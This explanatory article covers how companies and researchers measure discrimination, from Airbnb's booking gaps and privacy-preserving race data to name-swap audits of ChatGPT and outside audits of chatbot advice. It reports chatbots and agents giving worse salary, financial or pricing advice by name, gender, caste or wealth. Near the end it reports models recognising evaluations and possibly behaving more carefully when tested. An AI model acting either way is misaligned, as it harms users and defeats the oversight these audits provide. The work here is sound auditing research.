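Guests perceived as Asian or Latino were in between in both years. (Airbnb's first announcement gave 94.4% for Latino guests in 2021, probably a misprint, since Fortune (2022) and Airbnb's later report both give 93.4%.) Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap, because the standard error would be about 0.1 points if a tenth of the 2021 sample came from guests perceived as Black.

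Airbnb says the gap was "nearly cut in half". That is true in percentage points, but the relative gap shrank much less. In 2021, 8.6% of Black guests' booking attempts failed, compared with 5.9% of white guests', so Black guests' attempts were 1.46 times as likely to fail. In 2023 the rates were 5.2% and 3.8%, a ratio of 1.37. Failure rates fell for both groups, which narrows the gap in percentage points even when the relative disadvantage barely changes.

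Airbnb made several changes between the two measurements. Some hosts allow Instant Book only for guests whom every previous host has recommended. In November 2022 Airbnb began to relax this requirement, which it estimated would allow at least five million more people to qualify. It also made pending requests more prominent, so that hosts left fewer unanswered. Because its analysis had shown that Black and Latino guests had fewer reviews, it made reviews easier to get for people who travel on someone else's booking. The earlier decision to hide photos had closed the gap by less than half a point, or only about a fifth of its size at the time.

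Airbnb credits its changes with part of the improvement, but a comparison of two years can't separate their effect from other causes, such as hosts having more empty nights to fill. Airbnb seems not to have published newer rates since. In September 2026 its anti-discrimination page, *2024 update* (2024), still pointed readers to the 2024 report. Other rental platforms disclose even less. In *Airbnb Says It's Narrowed the Racial Gap in Booking Success Rates*, Skift called Airbnb the only one it knew of that shares such data.

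### Why the two gaps differ

Hosts may have discriminated less in 2021 than in 2015, but the experiment and the records would probably have produced different results even if both had covered the same month. The experiment isolates how hosts react to a name in a first message from a stranger with no reviews. Real guests choose their own trips and dates, and arrive with different numbers of reviews. Most use Instant Book, which gives the host no chance to refuse.

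Suppose, with invented numbers, that instant bookings always succeed, and that hosts accept 80% of white guests' requests but only 76% of identical requests from Black guests. Suppose also that 70% of white guests' bookings are instant, but only 65% of Black guests' are, because fewer of them have the reviews to qualify. The success rates are then

- white guests: 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 94.0%
- Black guests: 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.76 = 91.6%

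The records would show a gap of 2.4 points, while an experiment on requests would find a gap of 4 points. If hosts treated every request alike, Black guests would succeed 93.0% of the time (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.80), and a gap of one point would remain. Swapping the names on requests could not detect this remaining gap, which is disparate impact from the rule about reviews.

Airbnb needed both kinds of evidence. Through its records, it found the shortage of reviews, which an experiment with blank profiles could not have revealed. But the records alone couldn't have shown that hosts discriminate, because a 2.7-point gap could also arise if Black guests had fewer reviews or asked for busier weekends.

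The labels also changed meaning when Airbnb hid the photos. Before 2018 the partner's staff would have seen roughly what a host saw. Now a host deciding on a request sees the guest's first name but not the photo, while the partner sees both. The records may therefore count a Black guest called Ashley as Black even though the host had no idea of her race. This makes the published gap a worse measure of how hosts treat guests they believe to be Black, though a better measure of how Black guests fare. A chatbot company that copied the method would face a larger mismatch, because the person assigning labels would see only a name and a photo, while the model would have read months of conversation.

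### LinkedIn, Meta and self-reported race

Another option is to ask users their race. LinkedIn does this in a voluntary survey, but according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, the survey provides race or ethnicity for only about 6% of US members. That is still millions of people, so self-selection is a bigger problem than sample size. LinkedIn's researchers tried to correct for it by estimating how likely each member was to respond. The corrected results showed the right direction of the gaps but not a reliable size, and the researchers would have had to redo the correction for every product.

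LinkedIn therefore combines the survey answers with BISG probabilities, as Badrinarayanan and colleagues describe in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024). The system never assigns a member to a single race, and members can opt out of the measurement. It also adds a protection that Airbnb's design lacks, called differential privacy. A procedure M is differentially private if, for any two sets of records D and D′ that differ in one person, and any set of possible results S,

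- P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

When ε is small, the published result would have been almost as likely without any particular member's record, so it reveals very little about that member, whatever an attacker already knows. Analysts get this protection by adding random noise to the result. For a simple count with ε = 1, the usual noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people. That changes a success rate among 10,000 members by about 0.014 percentage points and a rate among 100 members by about 1.4 points, so the noise distorts the rates of small groups more.

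Meta addressed a different weakness: someone usually has to hold the answers. In 2022 it began inviting Instagram users to report their race in a survey run by the polling firm YouGov. Secure multiparty computation splits each answer into random-looking pieces and gives them to separate institutions. Suppose three users answer 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means Black. One institution receives the random digits 7, 2 and 5. The other receives 4, 8 and 6, chosen so that the last digit of each pair's sum is the true answer (7 + 4 = 11, 2 + 8 = 10, 5 + 6 = 11). Neither institution can learn the answers from its digits alone. Each adds up its own digits and shares only the total. The totals, 14 and 18, sum to 32, and the last digit, 2, is the number of Black users. Real systems use much larger numbers, and similar arithmetic can combine hidden answers with hidden outcomes to calculate each group's success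 rate.

This method lets a company use self-reported race without holding it, which avoids the errors that come from inferring race from surnames or relying on outside observers' judgments. It doesn't help with users who ignore the survey.

### What the law lets companies record

In US lending, records of race are missing partly because Regulation B, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars lenders from asking applicants about race or sex. The rule rests on the theory that a lender can't misuse what it doesn't know. Mortgage lenders are an exception and have to ask, which is why so much research on proxies uses mortgage data. A lender may also ask as part of a formal test of its own compliance. Airbnb, LinkedIn and chatbot companies face no such general ban. They lack records because they don't ask or because most users don't answer, and they may also fear leaks.

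In Europe, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies to process "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Sex and age are not special categories, so a chatbot company can compare women with men under the ordinary data-protection rules, but it needs an exception to compare ethnic groups.

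The EU's AI Act of 2024 supplied one such justification, for detecting and correcting bias, but at first only for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to companies that provide or use other AI systems and models, which would include most general-purpose chatbots. The amendment has been in force since July 27, 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

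The European Commission wanted to let companies use such data whenever it was "necessary" for the purpose. The EU's data-protection authorities objected in January 2026, as National Law Review reported, and the Council and Parliament restored the standard of "strictly necessary", according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The exception is now *Article 4a* of the EU AI Act. A company that relies on it has to limit reuse of the data, document who has access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. It also has to show that other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", would not work.

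Whether a company meets that last condition depends on what a name swap can measure. Prompts with invented names are synthetic data, so a company testing only whether its chatbot reacts to names would struggle to justify collecting its users' ethnicity. A company testing whether ethnic groups receive different advice has a much better case. Article 4a also bars other parties from receiving or accessing the sensitive data. That is hard to reconcile with Airbnb's use of an outside partner, unless regulators decide that a contractor working under the company's instructions doesn't count as another party.

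The article permits bias testing but does not require it. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for bias, but the 2026 amendment postponed it to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A further proposal to change EU privacy law was still pending in July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Should companies infer race at all?

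Critics of proxies object partly to the errors, which affect some groups more than others. Dasanaike found that surname methods misclassify many women who have taken a husband's name. Airbnb's published categories put everyone who isn't perceived as white, Black, Asian or Latino into "other/unknown", so a gap that affected only Native American guests would not show up.

They also object to strangers deciding what race someone is. A guest who considers herself Black but whom the partner's staff label white counts toward the white average. That is correct for studying how people react to her appearance, but it is an error when measuring how Black guests fare. Nobody asked for her consent either, and an opt-out like LinkedIn's helps only members who know that the measurement exists. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that leaked labels could harm people even when the labels are wrong.

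The best argument for measuring these gaps anyway is that individuals can't see them. At the 2021 rates, a Black guest who tried to book ten times would average 0.86 failures and a white guest 0.59. Neither could tell from experience that anything was wrong, so a company that waited for complaints would probably never learn the size of the problem. Edelman and colleagues also say that Airbnb repeatedly ignored allegations of discrimination before their study.

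Destroying the link between race labels and accounts addresses much of the worry about misuse, but not the objection about consent. Relying on volunteers would respect consent, but LinkedIn's experience suggests that the estimates could be badly off. Inferring race in aggregate therefore seems justified for a company that publishes the results and acts on them. If it does neither, its users bear the risk and get nothing in return. The case is weaker for chatbots when race is inferred from conversations, because people tell chatbots about their health, families and debts. Airbnb's partner saw a name and a photo that guests had chosen to show to strangers.

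## Replaying real chats under different names

A company can test its chatbot for discrimination without inferring users' race or sex from their conversations. In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, Eloundou and colleagues took real users' requests from the company's records, assigned made-up names to them at random, and had the chatbot answer them again. The combination of real requests and random names makes the study the closest counterpart so far to a correspondence audit of a chatbot in everyday use.

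### Fairness to the person who asks

Most earlier tests of bias in language models asked the model to judge people, for example by choosing whom to interview or whether to approve a loan. Eloundou and colleagues call this third-person fairness, because the person who might be treated unfairly is not the user. They study first-person fairness, which is fairness to the user. Any unfairness to a nurse named Maria is third-person when a hospital uses a chatbot to rank her job application, and first-person when she asks the chatbot what salary to request.

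To test how much the two kinds of request have in common, the researchers mixed 18,900 prompts from a public set of decision-making tests with 18,900 random English requests to ChatGPT. They converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and had a standard algorithm sort them into two groups. The groups matched the two sources 99.7% of the time. When people use ChatGPT for résumés, they mostly want help writing their own, not screening other people's, so results from screening tests may not carry over to real chats. But the test prompts were synthetic and may have differed from real chats in style as much as in subject. The sorting also doesn't show that a model biased on one kind of request would be fair on the other.

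First-person requests are also harder to score. An employer either calls an applicant or doesn't, and a call is clearly better. Two bedtime stories or two business plans have no such ranking, so the researchers needed another way to decide when a difference between answers was bad.

### From one request to two answers

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Software removes personal details from the chats before the researchers have access to them.
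2. The researchers keep only the first message of each chat, because it usually makes sense on its own.
3. A grader model, GPT-4o, sorts the requests by task. The researchers also use it to find and discard the few requests that contain the user's name or reveal the user's gender or race.
4. ChatGPT answers each request under a random name from each of the two groups being compared.
5. Software replaces the name with a placeholder wherever it appears in an answer. The researchers set refusals aside and analyze them separately.
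6. The grader compares the two answers without knowing which group each was for.
7. The researchers publish only totals and general descriptions.

The gender comparison used the 15 most common women's names and the 15 most common men's names among Americans born from 1960 to 2023. The race comparison used 40 names for each sex in each of four groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white). The Black names are highly distinctive, such as Lakisha and Deshawn, so the results don't cover Black users called Ashley or Anthony. The Asian women's names include In, My and Loan, and ChatGPT may not have recognized "My name is In" as an introduction.

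ChatGPT received the name as stored information, through either memory or custom instructions, and the results were similar for both. With custom instructions, it also received a standing message that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests and that it should acknowledge the profile only when a request directly relates to it. A name in the request itself, as in a pasted résumé, comes without that message and could have a larger effect.

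Replaying chats protects privacy better than Airbnb's method because nobody had to guess any user's group. The groups belonged to the invented names. The remaining risk was that researchers would read private conversations, so they developed the grader's instructions on two public collections of chats, LMSYS and WildChat, and then ran them on the private ones. The examples they published and showed to human raters also came from the public collections. The researchers suggest adding random noise to the totals, as LinkedIn does, if a company were to publish such reports regularly.

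This privacy prevents outsiders from checking the main results. But they can repeat the analysis of the public chats, and OpenAI published the system messages they need to imitate a stored name.

### Scoring a pair of answers

The grader sees a request and two answers, and chooses among three options. Giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, or giving them the other way round would be, or neither would. Let F be the share of pairs in which the answers that ChatGPT actually gave to the woman's and the man's names form a harmful stereotype, and R the share in which the reverse assignment would. The harmful-stereotype score for a request is

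- score = F − R

and the researchers average it over requests. Subtracting R removes differences that arise by chance. If ChatGPT picked each reading of the earlier "ECE" request half the time whatever the name, F and R would both be 25% and the score would be zero.

In fact, when the user was called Ashley, 48% of its answers were about early childhood education and 52% about electrical and computer engineering. For Anthony, the shares were 5% and 95%. If a is the share of education answers for the woman's name, b is the share for the man's, and the grader rates every mixed pair as harmful, then

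- F = a(1 − b) = 0.48 × 0.95 = 45.6%
- R = b(1 − a) = 0.05 × 0.52 = 2.6%
- score = a(1 − b) − b(1 − a) = a − b = 43%

In the earlier notation, a − b is the effect of the name when Y is one for an education answer and zero for an engineering answer. If the grader objected to only half of the mixed pairs, the score would be half as large, even though the name would affect the answers just as much. The score therefore depends on both how much the name changes the answer and how often the grader considers the change harmful.

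When the researchers labeled each answer with the group it was for, the grader classified almost any difference as a harmful stereotype. It often did so again after they swapped the labels, which contradicted its first classification. Hiding the groups reduced this problem, and the placeholders kept names in the answers from revealing them.

The grader also tended to favor one option regardless of which answer came first. The researchers therefore had it rate each pair in both orders, took the lower of the two probabilities for each conclusion, and rescaled the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the woman's answer comes first, and the grader gives a 60% probability to "stereotype", 10% to "reversed" and 30% to "neither". With the answers swapped, it gives 20%, 50% and 30%. The lower figures are 20%, 10% and 30%, which become 33%, 17% and 50% after rescaling. The probability of a stereotype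 is therefore 33%, down from 60% in the first order alone, so the pair counts as a weak stereotype rather than a probable one.

Refusals caused a different problem. ChatGPT sometimes refuses a request on one run and answers it on the next, and the grader was quite likely to call that a harmful difference too. Suppose the grader always does, and ChatGPT refuses 1% of requests at random under every name. About 2% of pairs would then contain one refusal. These would cancel out on average, but they would add so much noise that the researchers would need about 80,000 pairs for a score of 0.1% to reach twice its standard error, compared with about 5,000 without refusals. Excluding refusals makes small stereotypes detectable, but the score then can't show whether a chatbot refuses one group more often, so the researchers compared refusal rates separately.

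### What the replays found

The study covered six models that OpenAI offered in 2024, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. The grader tried to sort about a million requests into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code, within nine domains, such as employment and technology. About two-thirds of the requests didn't fit any task.

To look for differences in quality, the researchers had GPT-4o rate GPT-4o mini's answers to 100,000 random requests, including some outside the 66 tasks. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and politeness. Average ratings differed by less than 0.1% between women's and men's names and by at most 0.15% between racial groups, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is good evidence that GPT-4o mini didn't give noticeably sloppier answers to users with particular names, but weaker evidence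 that users got the same advice whatever their name, because GPT-4o rated each answer separately. A list of education projects and a list of engineering projects could both get full marks, as could salary suggestions of $86,000 and $92,000.

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), the company's public summary, reports harmful stereotypes in around 0.1% of cases overall. Story writing had the highest rate of any task, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rate of any model. The newer models stayed below 1% on every task. A story leaves the chatbot many choices, such as who the hero is and what she does for a living, and the name can influence each of them.

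An average this low could still include some large effects. If names affected one request in 430 as much as they affected the ECE request, and had no effect on the rest, the average score would also be 0.1%.

Few of the flagged differences seem to be due to chance. A chatbot that ignored names would produce pairs of responses that fit a stereotype and pairs that reversed it equally often. Across the 66 tasks, the reversed pairs were about a tenth as common.

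Eloundou and colleagues also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the late stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good answers. On a selection of tasks that had shown bias, the bias scores were about a fifth as high after this stage as before it. One public request was "What is 44:4". Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini's answer to Melissa described a ratio of adults to infants, and its answer to Anthony was about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Afterward, both names got the answer that 44 divided by 4 is 11. Some of the improvement may come from better answers in general, since a model that can answer correctly is less likely to rely on guesses based on the user's name.

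The score covers only differences that the grader labels as harmful stereotypes, so the researchers also searched for differences of any kind. They gave the grader seven requests at a time, each with both answers, and had it list recurring differences. The grader then merged duplicates and checked every pair of answers for each difference. The researchers kept the differences that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number tested.

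| Task | Difference | Group | Share of comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All requests | simpler explanations | women's names | 53% |
| All requests | more technical terms | men's names | 53% |
| Career advice | friendlier tone | women's names | 53.5% |
| Career advice | more detail | men's names | 51.7% |
| Recommendation letters | female pronouns | women's names | 53.1% |
| Debugging code | shorter answers | women's names | 50.8% |

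A share of 50% would mean no difference. The pronouns in recommendation letters may reflect a reasonable guess that the user is the letter's subject, since people sometimes draft a letter about themselves for someone else to sign. Women's names also led to more stories with female heroes, which some users would like and others wouldn't.

The simpler explanations are more troubling, because a programmer called Melissa has no reason to want a less technical answer than one called Anthony, and the difference did not show up in the separate quality ratings. But human raters agreed only weakly with the grader about which answers used simple language, so this result is less certain than it looks from the percentages.

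### How well the grader matches people

The researchers checked the grader's judgments of stereotypes against those of people recruited online from 48 mostly English-speaking countries. For each comparison, 40 people rated each of about 50 pairs of answers, half of them from each of the two groups being compared. The table shows how closely GPT-4o's ratings followed the average human rating.

| Stereotypes compared | Correlation | Agreement on direction |
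| --- | --- | --- |
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 42% |

With only 50 pairs, even these figures are rough. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.77 to 0.92 for gender and about 0.07 to 0.56 for the Hispanic comparison. The grader is fairly reliable for gender but close to useless for stereotypes about Hispanic users.

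GPT-4o was also grading its own company's models, including itself. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have criticized this practice, and they tried graders from two other companies. For gender, the ratings from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had correlations of 0.85 and 0.84 with people's ratings, almost the same as GPT-4o's. The researchers conclude that outside graders are not substantially better. That is true for gender, but for the Hispanic comparison the largest Llama model had a correlation of 0.69, twice GPT-4o's.

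The grader found fewer racial stereotypes than gender stereotypes, and the researchers advise less confidence in the racial results. They are right, because a grader that fails to recognize racial stereotypes would also find few of them.

### Is the rate really 0.1%?

A grader's mistakes tend to make a chatbot look fairer than it is. Because the grader isn't told which answer went to which group, its random false alarms are split equally between stereotyped and reversed pairs, so they cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other. But missing real pairs lowers the score. If the grader detected only 40% of each kind, a true score of 0.25% would be measured as 0.1%. Mistakes could also make the chatbot look less fair than it is if the grader consistently labeled answers harmful when people wouldn't.

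The check against human raters can't show how many stereotypes the grader missed. The researchers chose the 50 pairs to cover the range of the grader's ratings, but in ordinary traffic it rates nearly every pair as harmless. If it missed a stereotype in one of every 200 pairs it rated harmless, the true rate would be about 0.6%, six times the published one, but a random sample of 50 pairs would most likely include none of the missed stereotypes.

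The average also gives each domain equal weight, and each task equal weight within its domain, so it isn't the rate for a typical chat. Rap songs count as much as poems, however often people ask for either. OpenAI separately reports that fewer than 1% of "name-based differences" reflected a harmful stereotype. That figure is easy to confuse with the 0.1%, which is a share of all cases, including those in which the name made no difference. If the name changed the substance of one answer in ten, 0.1% of all cases would be 1% of the changed ones.

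The biggest limitation is that the score counts stereotypes and doesn't measure losses. Suppose a chatbot's salary suggestions average $88,000 under women's names and $90,000 under men's, with a standard deviation of $5,000 for each. The woman's figure will be lower in 61% of pairs and higher in 39%. The instructions tell the grader to disregard "minor differences" but don't define them for numbers. A grader that flagged every lower figure would produce a score of 22% (61% minus 39%), one that ignored differences of up to $10,000 would produce 8%, and one that treated all the differences as minor would produce zero. In all three cases, a woman who followed the advice would ask for $2,000 less on average. For questions like this, an auditor would learn more by recording the dollar figures than by asking a grader about stereotypes.

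Eloundou and colleagues list other limits. They tested mainly English text, two genders and four racial groups. Swapping names can't detect the effects of differences in what people write about and how they write. The study also used only first messages, so it would miss a bias that appears after several exchanges, such as a chatbot giving in sooner to one group of users when they push back.

Gendered names probably had little effect on most of ChatGPT's answers in 2024, and the gender result is the best supported in the study. But the 0.1% figure is better used to compare models scored by the same grader than to estimate the share of users who were treated unfairly.

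### The test in later system cards

OpenAI said in 2024 that it had made this method part of its standard evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with a family of models in July 2026, includes a much smaller version of the method. In each test conversation, the user first gives a name, such as Ashley or Brian. The model greets the user by name, and the user then makes a request, such as asking for a fairy tale. The test compares only male and female names, so it doesn't cover race, where the original study was weakest.

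OpenAI chose the requests, just over 600 in all, because they had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. It considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in normal use. The card presents the scores in a chart and doesn't discuss how the models compare.

Using difficult requests reduces the number of pairs the test needs. By the same calculation as for refusals, a score of 1% reaches twice its standard error with about 500 pairs, compared with 5,000 for a score of 0.1%. OpenAI still uses GPT-4o as the grader, although its models are now several generations newer. An old grader may miss things that a newer one would detect, but replacing it could change scores even if the models behaved the same.

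Dividing by ten is harder to defend. The factor may have been right for GPT-4o mini, but a newer model may have improved most on the kinds of request where earlier tests found problems. Suppose it scores 6% on the difficult requests, which OpenAI would report as 0.6%. If that is only three times its rate on ordinary requests, the real rate is 2%.

The choice of requests also favors newer models. Some requests probably made the list because GPT-4o mini happened to do badly on them during selection, so even GPT-4o mini would likely score better on a second run. And if a new model has a bias that GPT-4o mini lacked, the list may not include the requests that would reveal it.

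OpenAI now has a tool that could replace this guesswork. For the same system card, it took recent ChatGPT conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It removed the last answer from each conversation, had GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, write a new one, and counted how often the new answers broke its content rules. This "deployment simulation" detected a rise in prohibited sexual content from 0.05% with the previous model to 0.07% with the new one. Those rates are lower than the 2024 stereotype rate, so OpenAI could presumably measure stereotypes in ordinary conversations too, without relying on a list of difficult requests or a factor of ten.

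An audit of real chats would have to replay each conversation under two names, which is harder with a long conversation than with a first message. If a user has mentioned her pregnancy, changing her name to Brian would make the conversation implausible. The researchers would have to discard or rewrite such conversations, and the discarded ones might be those in which the user's gender matters most.

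Models are also less likely to notice that they are being tested when the test replays real conversations. OpenAI searched GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning for signs that the model was thinking about how it would be graded, and found very few in the replayed conversations but considerably more in some artificial tests. A user who announces a name and then asks for a fairy tale may look like a fairness test to a capable model, which might then answer more carefully than usual.

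Replays don't remove the problem entirely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a simulation with 54,218 of the company's internal coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card's chapters on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment don't include a name test, though OpenAI may still run one.

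## Testing chatbot advice from outside the company

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its users' chats, but they can pay to send their own prompts to its models through an API (application programming interface). A program can submit thousands of prompts this way and save the answers. The researchers write a prompt, vary a name or a stated trait, and ask for something they can record as a number, such as a salary or a price. They can then compare averages without a grader model, but they don't know how often real users send prompts like theirs.

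### Early tests with names

Early audits mostly tested third-person fairness. In *Computer says 'no'*, Lippens (2023) had GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, screen job applicants in Belgium. He took 1,920 real vacancies from the Flemish public employment service and matched each with 18 CVs identical except for the name. The names signaled nine ethnic backgrounds and both sexes. Over about eight hours, GPT-3.5 read each of the 34,560 combinations separately and scored the applicant's chance of an interview from 1 to 100.

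Dutch names averaged 67.6 points. The other groups scored between 1.0 and 2.4 points lower, and the gap was smallest for white American names and largest for Eastern European ones. Lippens attributes the gap for white American names partly to the prompts being in Dutch, since white Americans are a majority group in their own country. Black American names scored 0.9 points below white American names, and women and men scored about the same.

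Such small differences can still affect who gets an interview, because GPT-3.5 gave a score of 50 or 70 in two-thirds of cases. An employer who invited everyone who scored at least 60 would invite 74.9% of applicants with Dutch names and 69.2% of the others.

In *What's in a Name?*, Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024) tested advice rather than screening. They wrote 42 prompts, combined each with 40 names, and ran every combination 100 times on GPT-4, which produced 168,000 answers. The prompts asked what to offer for a bicycle, car or house, what starting salary to offer a job candidate, or how well a chess player, politician or athlete would do. The name always belonged to someone other than the user, such as the seller. In the purchase prompts, a lower figure might help the user at the seller's expense.

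The researchers used the first names that Gaddis's respondents had recognized most reliably, and paired every Black name with the surname Washington and every white name with Becker. They also varied how much the prompt revealed about the item for sale. The table shows GPT-4's average suggested offers.

| Item | Details in the prompt | Black names | White names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bicycle | none | $74 | $154 |
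| Bicycle | make, model and year | $338 | $342 |
| Bicycle | the same, plus a $500 valuation | $394 | $394 |
| House | none | $351,640 | $348,488 |
| House | size and location | $275,710 | $302,528 |
| House | the same, plus a $500,000 valuation | $449,412 | $449,675 |

The bicycle gap came almost entirely from white men's names, for which the average was $226, compared with $61 to $86 for the other three groups. Including a valuation removed nearly all the differences, but including a description without one sometimes made them larger. Some of GPT-4's answers about the house included the assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighborhood.

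Haim and colleagues conclude that the advice systematically disadvantages Black people and women, but their salary results are more mixed. When the prompt gave no details, GPT-4 suggested offering $75,828 to software developers with Black names and $74,488 to those with white names. It suggested about $3,600 less for female lawyers than for male ones, but about $600 more when the prompt included a previous salary.

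Other researchers have found gaps in the opposite direction. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues changed the names and other signs of identity in 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. The eight models they tested generally rated women and minority applicants moderately higher than men and white applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of 14 models as résumé screeners, found that the gap varied with a model's release date. OpenAI's 2023 model favored white names by 2.1 percentage points, its 2024 model favored Black names by 0.6 points, and its 2026 model showed no racial gap. The early findings are therefore a poor guide to how current models treat job applicants.

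### Salary advice

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) ran the closest test of the salary case in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*. They collected 86,000 answers in two experiments. In the smaller one, they based open-ended requests on how professionals had used an AI negotiation coach. Each request explicitly identified the user as a man or a woman, aged 35 or 45, in one of three management jobs. Over 6,000 requests, the recommended salary was on average $2,408 higher when the user was identified as a man, with a 95% interval of about $2,100 to $2,700.

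The larger experiment used stereotypically white first names with matching pronouns. The researchers sent 20,000 requests to each of four models, and all four recommended more for men.

| Model | Average gap in favor of men |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $1,594 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $15,915 |
| All four models | $5,820 |

Claude's result accounts for most of the overall figure. The average for the other three models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, is only about $2,500. Born and colleagues put more weight on the consistent direction than on the overall average.

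We can't tell how much of the gap came from the names, because the pronouns changed too. People don't usually call themselves "she" or "he", so the experiment is more like a request about a candidate than one from a user whose name is in a profile. The larger gap in this experiment also doesn't mean that names matter more than an explicit statement, because the prompts differed in other ways.

The advice also differed on terms other than salary. The models ranked 25 terms that a candidate could negotiate, and the odds of giving remote work a higher priority were 2.3 times as high for women as for men. They gave stock options and relocation assistance a higher priority for men. These differences closely matched 500 Americans' judgments about which terms suit a traditional breadwinner and which suit a caregiver. The models may have been predicting what women and men tend to want, but Born and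 colleagues point out that applying a group average to someone who has stated no preference is statistical discrimination.

### Financial advice in India

Gender may also affect investment advice. According to SmarterArticles' *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (2026), Foltyn and Olsson found that 33 language models advised men to put an average of 1.8 percentage points more in shares than women. Mahajan (2026) reports a much larger gap in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, which contains 31,734 answers from GPT-4o. Each prompt described an invented Indian person using explicit labels instead of a name. The labels always included gender, and others covered age, education, employment, caste or district.

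The prompts didn't include how much money the person had. GPT-4o gave advice and estimated the person's wealth, income and savings before and after following it. In the simplest set of prompts, the estimates after the advice were 46.8% higher for men than for women, but much of that gap was there before the advice. The starting estimates were 264,700 rupees for men and 165,400 for women. The projected gains were about 122,000 rupees for men and 98,000 for women, so following the advice added 24,000 rupees to the gap.

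When given caste labels, GPT-4o also projected that people from the Scheduled Castes, the groups once called untouchable, would end up with 114,000 rupees less than people in the General category. Adding caste left the gender gap at 49.4%, but adding the person's district seemed to shrink it greatly.

| Men's resources after advice, compared with women's | No district | District given |
| --- | --- | --- |
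| Mean | 46.8% higher | 7.9% higher |
| Median | 20.0% higher | 15.4% higher |

Mahajan suggests that GPT-4o relies less on gender when the prompt includes where someone lives, but age could also explain the result. The prompts without a district covered 13 ages from 18 to 70, and GPT-4o gave the oldest people far more wealth, while the prompts with a district covered a single age. The median, which a few very wealthy older people can't distort, changed much less than the mean.

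The evidence that the advice itself differed is weaker than the evidence about assumed wealth. In a grader model's assessments, men more often got suggestions about investing and starting a business, and women about cautious saving and community support, but Mahajan's keyword counts showed little difference in the topics covered.

### Shopping agents and wealth

An AI agent can search for products and read a user's email as well as answer questions. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), researchers at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, tested in *Et Tu, Brute?* whether such agents recommend more expensive options to richer users. They ran about 325,000 trials on 13 models, using 32 invented users who differed in wealth, employment, health, recent life events and neighborhood but were all named Alex. For every user, the agent recommended five options from the same 200 flights, 200 health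 insurance plans or 200 doctoral programs.

Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every category with usable results. When agents could look up the user's profile, Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest price gaps, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance, compared with $92 and $122 for GPT-5.5. Most of this effect came from explicit profile fields. When the researchers blocked the financial field, Opus's gap for flights fell to $4. But when they replaced the profile with an inbox of ten emails, with clues such as a tax filing, a gap of $59 remained.

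Wealth is not a protected trait like race or sex, and a rich traveler may want a better seat. But that preference doesn't justify recommending a more expensive flight when the user asks for the cheapest one. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights that averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones, though the gap was only about $20 for Opus and GPT-5. Stating a price limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, much as stating a valuation did in the bicycle prompts.

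### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot a yes-or-no question, such as whether a user should ask for a raise, and compares the share of "yes" answers under two sets of names. With n independent answers per group and a "yes" rate near p, the standard error of the difference is √(2p(1 − p)/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap d at the usual 5% level, she needs d to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

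- n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²

Detecting a gap of one percentage point around 50% takes 16 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0001, or 40,000 answers per group. Detecting a gap of five points takes 1,600. For a dollar figure, the variance σ² replaces p(1 − p), which gives the hundred runs per name in the example of the two nurses.

By this standard the 2026 studies are large. Born and colleagues had 10,000 answers per gender for each model, enough to detect a gap of 0.04 standard deviations, and the smallest gap they found was 0.14. But the formula assumes independent answers, and repeating questions with the same names can't average out the differences between those names, as the example of Emily and Lakisha showed.

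Suppose the auditor uses k names per group and collects m answers for each. If a share ρ of the variation in answers comes from differences between names in the same group, then

- effective number of answers = km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 20 names, 100 answers each and ρ = 1%, her 2,000 answers give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. Repeating each name more often would not raise the effective number above k/ρ, or 2,000. To match 40,000 independent answers, she would need more than 400 names per group.

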